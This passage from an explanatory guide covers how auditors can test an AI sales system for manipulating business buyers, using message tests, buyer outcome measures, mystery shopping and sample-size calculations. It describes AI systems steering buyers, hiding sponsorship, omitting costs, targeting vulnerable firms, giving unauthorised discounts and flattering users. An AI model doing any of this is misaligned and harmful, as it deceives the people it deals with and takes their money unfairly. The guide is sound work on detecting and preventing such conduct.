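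Simulated buyers can also make manipulation look more common than it is. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of replies with a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the other. The auditor should therefore use at least two simulated buyers to search for failures, but measure the rate of manipulative tactics in the seller's real messages.

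### What message tests miss

Message tests miss the selective targeting described earlier. If the firm's software sends an honest but insistent email about breakdowns only to companies that have recently paid a bill late, every copy will pass the tests. The auditor has to match the message log with the lead records and compare the companies that received the email with those that did not to notice the pattern. *TourMart* has a similar gap because it holds the recommended trip fixed. An agent that always picked the hotel with the highest commission and described it in plain words would show no steering.

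The text of a message also doesn't show when it was sent. The firm's contract allows cancellation in one fortnight a year, and a reminder about that fortnight is helpful a month beforehand but nearly worthless at six in the evening on the last day. The auditor can find badly timed reminders by comparing the times in the log with the dates in the contracts.

The hardest case is a series of true statements that together create a false belief. Over three months, the manager might receive twelve accurate emails about fuel savings, none of which mentions the £6,000 installation charge. No single email had to mention it. The auditor can give the whole series to someone who doesn't know the product, ask what three years of the software would cost and how to cancel, and compare the answers with the contract. A language model can answer the same questions for thousands of conversations, much as Abdulhai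 and colleagues estimated buyers' beliefs about a house. But a paid reader who reads all twelve emails in one afternoon may notice the missing charge more easily than a manager who skims one a week between calls.

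## Auditing what happens to buyers

Suppose the manager who skimmed those twelve emails signs the contract. An auditor can't tell from the emails alone whether the manager's company ends up worse off. To find out, the auditor has to follow real buyers after the sale and compare them with buyers the system did not influence.

### What the seller's records can show

| Measure | A bad result | Why it can mislead |
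|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | More customers leave early | The contract may not allow it, and a model rewarded for sales net of cancellations may have learned to avoid them without becoming more honest |
| Disputes | Customers withhold payment or send a lawyer's letter | A small firm may not be able to afford a lawyer |
| Complaints | More customers write to the seller or a regulator | Most unhappy customers may never complain |
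| Unused licences | A haulier pays for 40 vehicles and uses the software in 15 | The cause may be a poor rollout or a lost delivery contract |
| Renewal | Fewer customers renew | The result may take three years, and automatic renewal hides discontent |
| Price against comparable buyers | First-time buyers pay £900 per vehicle and similar experienced buyers pay £600 | The comparison misses a price that is too high for everyone |
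| Buyer survey | Customers cannot state the full cost, or would not sign again | Few customers answer, and a misled customer may be content |

Unused licences and prices have one advantage over the rest: the auditor can calculate them even if the buyer has noticed nothing wrong.

An audit that counts only cancellations misses most buyers who regret a purchase. In a survey of more than 3,400 software buyers by Gartner Digital Markets, which runs a software marketplace, 60% had regretted a purchase, but only 24% of those buyers had cancelled the contract.

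Regret is also weak evidence of manipulation. According to G2 Digital Markets' *The State of Software Buying in 2026*, about 45% of 3,385 business buyers regretted at least one software purchase from the previous 18 months. Nearly nine in ten of them also had trouble introducing new software, such as failed integrations and delays. If 45% of the route-planning firm's customers had regrets, the auditor would learn little from that without a comparison group.

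### Asking buyers whether they would decide the same again

Medical researchers already have a survey for this, the Decision Regret Scale. It asks how far people agree with five statements: it was the right decision, I regret the choice, I would make the same choice again, the choice did me a lot of harm, and the decision was wise. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains that each answer becomes a number from 0 to 100, with the two negative statements reversed, and that the score is the average. A manager who mildly agrees with the three positive statements and mildly disagrees with the two negative ones scores 25.

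*The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) found that the scale also worked well for everyday decisions among 2,534 Italian students. Students who favoured a rational decision-making style reported more regret, so the score partly depends on the person answering.

A manager who never learns that the deadline was false may score 0, so the auditor should ask once, show the customer the full three-year cost, rivals' prices and the installation diary, and then ask again.

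In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a search engine or a chatbot. Participants could keep the book or take $1. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

When the chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points in the search group. About a third had kept the book at first, so a 5-point drop is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

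The drop may understate the harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse than the others on average. It may also overstate the harm, because some people may have given up a book they liked out of resentment at the steering. An auditor can reduce the second problem by giving customers in every group the same neutral fact sheet, without suggesting that anyone manipulated them. Asking them directly about manipulation would be little use, since only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

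A seller could give customers a reason to answer the second question carefully, as the $1 did, by letting a random sample of them leave their contracts free of charge after reading the fact sheet. The seller would lose some contracts, but mostly ones the customers did not want.

Buyers' written comments can help the auditor separate bad selling from a bad rollout. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts regret only when the person links it to the AI's influence. Under that rule, the auditor would count "we signed because of the deadline" but not "we never trained the dispatchers". The rule will miss buyers who don't know what influenced them, so it can't replace a comparison group.

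Another medical measure is whether a choice was informed. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* used it as the main outcome of a randomised trial. A woman's choice to accept or decline screening counted as informed if she knew enough about screening and the choice matched her attitude to it.

For route-planning software, the auditor could ask about the full cost, the installation charge, the contract length, the two-week cancellation period and the older trackers. A manager who gets four of the five right has made an informed choice if they want the software and sign, or don't want it and refuse. A manager who signs without knowing about the £6,000 charge might well fail the test despite feeling happy.

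*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* reviews criticisms that the measure has an arbitrary pass mark and doesn't assess how people thought the decision over. The auditor should at least set the pass mark before seeing any answers.

### Buyers who never complain

Many buyers who know they were cheated do not complain. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found that victims complained to anyone beyond family and friends in only about 45% of cases. Few of these complaints may reach the authorities. Raval, in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, found several orders of magnitude fewer recorded complaints than victims in four enforcement cases. Both studies concern consumers rather than businesses. A company that never learns it was misled will not complain, so an auditor has to look at sales that drew no complaints.

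British banks had to do this for small and medium-sized businesses that had bought protection against interest rate changes. Towler's *FSA confirms full interest rate swap mis-selling review* reports that the regulator looked at 173 sales in a pilot. The FCA's *Interest rate hedging products (IRHP)* (2016) reports that by late 2016 the banks had reviewed nearly 31,000 sales and an independent firm had checked each one.

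The banks excluded about 35% of the sales because the customers counted as sophisticated. Of the more than 18,000 other sales whose buyers did not opt out, around 80% led to an offer of redress. Customers had accepted offers worth about £2.2 billion by September 2016. For one product, the interest-rate cap, the banks reviewed a sale only if the customer complained, and customers who did not know that anything was wrong had no reason to complain.

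Such a review depends on records, because an auditor cannot check what a salesperson promised on a call without a recording. In January 2026 the Justice Department's *Dun & Bradstreet to Pay $5.7M to Resolve Alleged Violations* announced a settlement with the company, which sells credit services to small businesses. The government alleged that Dun & Bradstreet had sent customers inaccurate renewal prices, misrepresented products in sales calls and failed to keep all the call recordings that an earlier order required.

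An auditor can also create new records by mystery shopping, in which trained people pose as customers. In a study of life insurance in India, nine shoppers completed 823 meetings with agents, according to IFMR LEAD. They memorised scripts that a former insurance salesperson had written, and filled in a form straight after each meeting. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, neither the shoppers nor their manager knew the hypotheses.

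The insurance agents gave misleading advice and tended to recommend products that paid them a high commission, even when those products did not suit the customer. In an early draft, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar report that agents recommended whole-life insurance, the high-commission product, more often to less sophisticated customers.

For the route-planning firm, the auditor could pay 20 real hauliers to act as mystery shoppers, going through the sales process but stopping before they sign the contract. Unlike a test of the model's messages, this would cover what salespeople say on the phone and the final contract terms. The seller must not know which leads are shoppers. Mystery shopping shows how the seller treats buyers, but it can't show how a purchase turns out, because the shoppers don't buy.

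### Why comparing customers goes wrong

To measure outcomes, the seller should assign leads at random to the system or to a comparison group. If the comparison group gets no AI, the audit measures the effect of using the system. Tannenbaum proposes a trial that would also compare an agent instructed to serve the buyer with the same agent instructed to sell, which would isolate the effect of the sales instruction.

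The main trap comes after the assignment, when someone compares only the leads that bought.

| | Comparison group | System |
|---|---|---|
| Leads assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Contracts signed | 200 | 300 |
| Cancellations | 20 | 30 |
| Cancellations per contract | 10% | 10% |
| Cancellations per 1,000 leads | 2 | 3 |

The cancellation rate per contract can hide harm to some customers. Suppose an AI sales system signs 300 customers, 200 of whom would have signed without it. Its false promises raise cancellations among those 200 from 20 to 26. The other 100 happen to suit the software being sold, and only 4 of them cancel. The overall rate is 10% with or without the system, because the low rate among the new customers offsets the increase among the others.

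Cancellation rates can also make an honest system look as if it misleads buyers. By answering hesitant companies' questions, the system may bring in customers who are more likely to leave whatever anyone tells them, and its cancellation rate per contract will then rise.

Only companies that bought can cancel. Random assignment made the two groups of leads alike, but the system then changed which leads became customers, so the customers in the two groups may differ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where some outcomes exist only for patients who survive, and in economics, where wages exist only for people with jobs.

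*Latent Stratification for Incrementality Experiments* (2019) distinguishes "always-buyers", who would buy anyway, from buyers whom the marketing influenced. In the example, 2% of leads are always-buyers and 1% are influenced, assuming that the system never deters a company that would have signed. But the auditor can't tell which customers are which. The cancellation rate among always-buyers could therefore be anywhere from 0, if all 30 cancellations came from influenced buyers, to 15%, if none did. That range is too wide for a useful comparison with the 10% rate without the system.

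Counting cancellations per lead assigned avoids that problem because leads that buy nothing stay in the count. Cancellations rise from 2 per 1,000 leads without the system to 3 with it. But a system that sold more without misleading anyone would also bring more cancellations, so the auditor should count good purchases too. Suppose a satisfied customer gains £3,000, one who cancels loses £8,000 and a lead that buys nothing gains and loses nothing. Buyers then gain an average of £38 per lead without the system and £57 with it. If 90 of the system's 300 customers had cancelled instead of 30, buyers would have lost an average of £9 per lead.

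In the Javo trial, Tannenbaum counted complaints per visitor, but returns per order and cancellations per booking. The cancellation rate per booking was slightly lower with Javo than without an agent, but this can hide a rise in cancellations per visitor. If bookings per visitor rose by 8%, as conversion did across all the sites, cancellations per visitor rose by about 5%.

The informed-choice survey avoids the trap as well, because companies that refused the offer can answer it.

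### How many customers an audit needs

An audit of harm has to do more than find no significant difference, since a very small test will seldom find one. It has to rule out a rise larger than some margin. The standard formula, from Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, is

n = f × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where n is the number of customers in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the true cancellation rates and d is the margin. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of passing a harmless system, f is (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18. If both rates are 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points,

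n = 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,780

If 2% of leads sign a contract, the seller needs about 139,000 leads in each group. The route-planning firm has 5,000 leads in total, and many business sellers will never have that many in each group.

This simple figure also ignores the selection trap, because it assumes the seller randomly assigned customers when it actually assigned leads. Counted per lead, the cancellation rate is 0.2% and the margin shrinks to 0.04 percentage points. The formula then gives about 154,000 leads per group, provided the system doesn't change the number of sales. A system that increased sales by 10% through honest means would use up half the margin.

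Checking several measures takes more customers still. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. If a system must pass every guardrail metric, adding guardrails doesn't make it easier for a harmful system to pass, so each test can keep a 5% significance level. But a harmless system has more chances to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent guardrails, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 4,450 customers per group.

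An auditor may find no cases of a rare but serious event, such as a haulier being unable to pay its drivers because of a charge nobody mentioned, in n conversations. The true rate could still be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval), as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. Finding none in 3,000 conversations therefore allows a rate of 0.1%, or 100 events in the next 100,000 conversations. The rule assumes that the auditor would have noticed the event, but a haulier's cash crisis may come months after the conversation.

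### What a small seller can do

Sellers that use the same vendor's software can pool their results. At 10,000 leads each, 28 sellers would reach the 278,000 leads that the simple calculation requires for two groups. Each seller should keep its own comparison group, because customers and contracts differ between sellers. Tannenbaum estimated Javo's effect on each website separately and then averaged the results. The average revenue gain was 10.0%, but the predicted range for a new site was 2.3% to 17.7%. A pooled result for harm could likewise hide one seller whose buyers do much worse. An outside auditor should hold the data, because the vendor has a reason to drop clients with bad results from the average.

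A small seller can also watch for large harms as results come in. Detecting a rise in cancellations from 10% to 20% takes only about 155 customers per group, or 7,750 leads. Repeated checks need a statistical test designed for them, because applying an ordinary 5% test ten times as the data build up gives nearly a 20% chance of a false alarm. Tannenbaum used a suitable test each week, and the trial's stopping rules paused agents on two sites for a total of five site-days over unauthorised discounts. Such monitoring can stop a bad system early, but it can't prove that a system is safe.

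Earlier measures need fewer customers if only larger changes matter. If 80% of customers know the full cost on the day they sign, ruling out a 10-point fall takes about 200 answers per group, and the seller doesn't have to wait for a renewal. The auditor should also survey leads that refused to buy, to avoid the selection trap.

A small seller should give more weight to message tests. A firm with 100 customers can learn almost nothing from its cancellations, but it may still have 20,000 messages, enough to estimate fairly well how often they use a given tactic.

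### Small firms, first-time buyers and new versions

An average can hide harm to the buyers who are easiest to mislead. If first-time buyers are a fifth of customers and 18% of them cancel, compared with 8% of other customers, the overall cancellation rate is 10%. At an 18% cancellation rate, the formula requires about 4,560 first-time buyers per group. To get that many, the seller would need about 22,800 customers, and therefore about 1.14 million leads, per group.

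*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule for rare events also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations were with first-time buyers and none of them had a serious event, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 2%. The auditor should choose two or three subgroups in advance, such as small firms and first-time buyers, because testing 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level would produce one false alarm on average. The survey should include a larger share of these subgroups than the customer base does.

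Each new version of the model needs its own tests of the messages it writes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. The company released the update after a small trial with users went well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later and promised to block future releases over such doubts, even when trial results looked good.

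A seller that retrains its system every month can't wait for a year of cancellation data before each release. It can run the message tests and a few mystery-shopping visits before each release, record which version wrote to each lead, and keep using an older, audited version for a random share of leads. If the reward or the source of training data changes, the seller should start a new outcome audit.

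### Four verdicts

A system fails the message tests if its tactic rate, corrected for the judge model's mistakes, is above the limit in any group of buyers. It fails on outcomes if buyers do worse than the comparison group by more than the agreed margin. If an audit finds no harm, the report should state whether the evidence rules harm out or there were too few customers to tell.

| Message tests | Outcomes | What the seller should do | Who should decide |
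|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No measured harm | Keep the system and a comparison group, and repeat the tests after each retraining | The product manager, once the auditor has signed off |
| Tactics found | No measured harm | Stop the messages concerned, correct false claims with the buyers who received them, fix the reward and test again | A compliance officer or director with no sales bonus |
| Clean | Harm found | Stop expanding, then check targeting, timing, omissions, salespeople's calls, contract terms and the rollout | A director outside sales, with the auditor and customer support |
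| Tactics found | Harm found | Switch the system off, review every affected sale and offer refunds or a free exit | The board or owner, with an independent reviewer |

If auditors find that buyers were harmed but see no manipulative tactics, the harm may have nothing to do with what the AI wrote. For example, the system may be selling more software than the support team can install. The customers need help whatever the cause, so the seller should offer it before the investigation ends.

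Sellers will argue most about a system that uses manipulative tactics but causes no measured harm. They can fairly say that how often a system uses these tactics is a poor predictor of the effect on buyers, so removing them may reduce sales without protecting anyone. Human coders also disagree about which mild cases count. If the seller switches the system off, its leads go back to salespeople, who may use the same tactics on the phone without leaving a log.

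The case against passing it is stronger. For most business sellers, an audit that measures no harm will have had too few customers to detect any. Buyers can also gain on average while some are harmed. In the example with 300 contracts, buyers as a whole gained £19 more per lead with the system, yet its false promises led to six extra cancellations among companies that would have signed anyway. Akbulut and colleagues argue that attempts at manipulation can harm people whatever their effect, and that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one. A system whose reward tolerates an ineffective trick this month may also learn one that works next month.

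A system that makes false claims or keeps pressing after a refusal should fail the audit, even if the outcomes look good. A conditional pass is reasonable when coders disagree about whether a message contains a manipulative tactic, as they might over a true but insistent reminder. Before the system receives a conditional pass, the seller should have enough data to rule out harm to small firms and first-time buyers.
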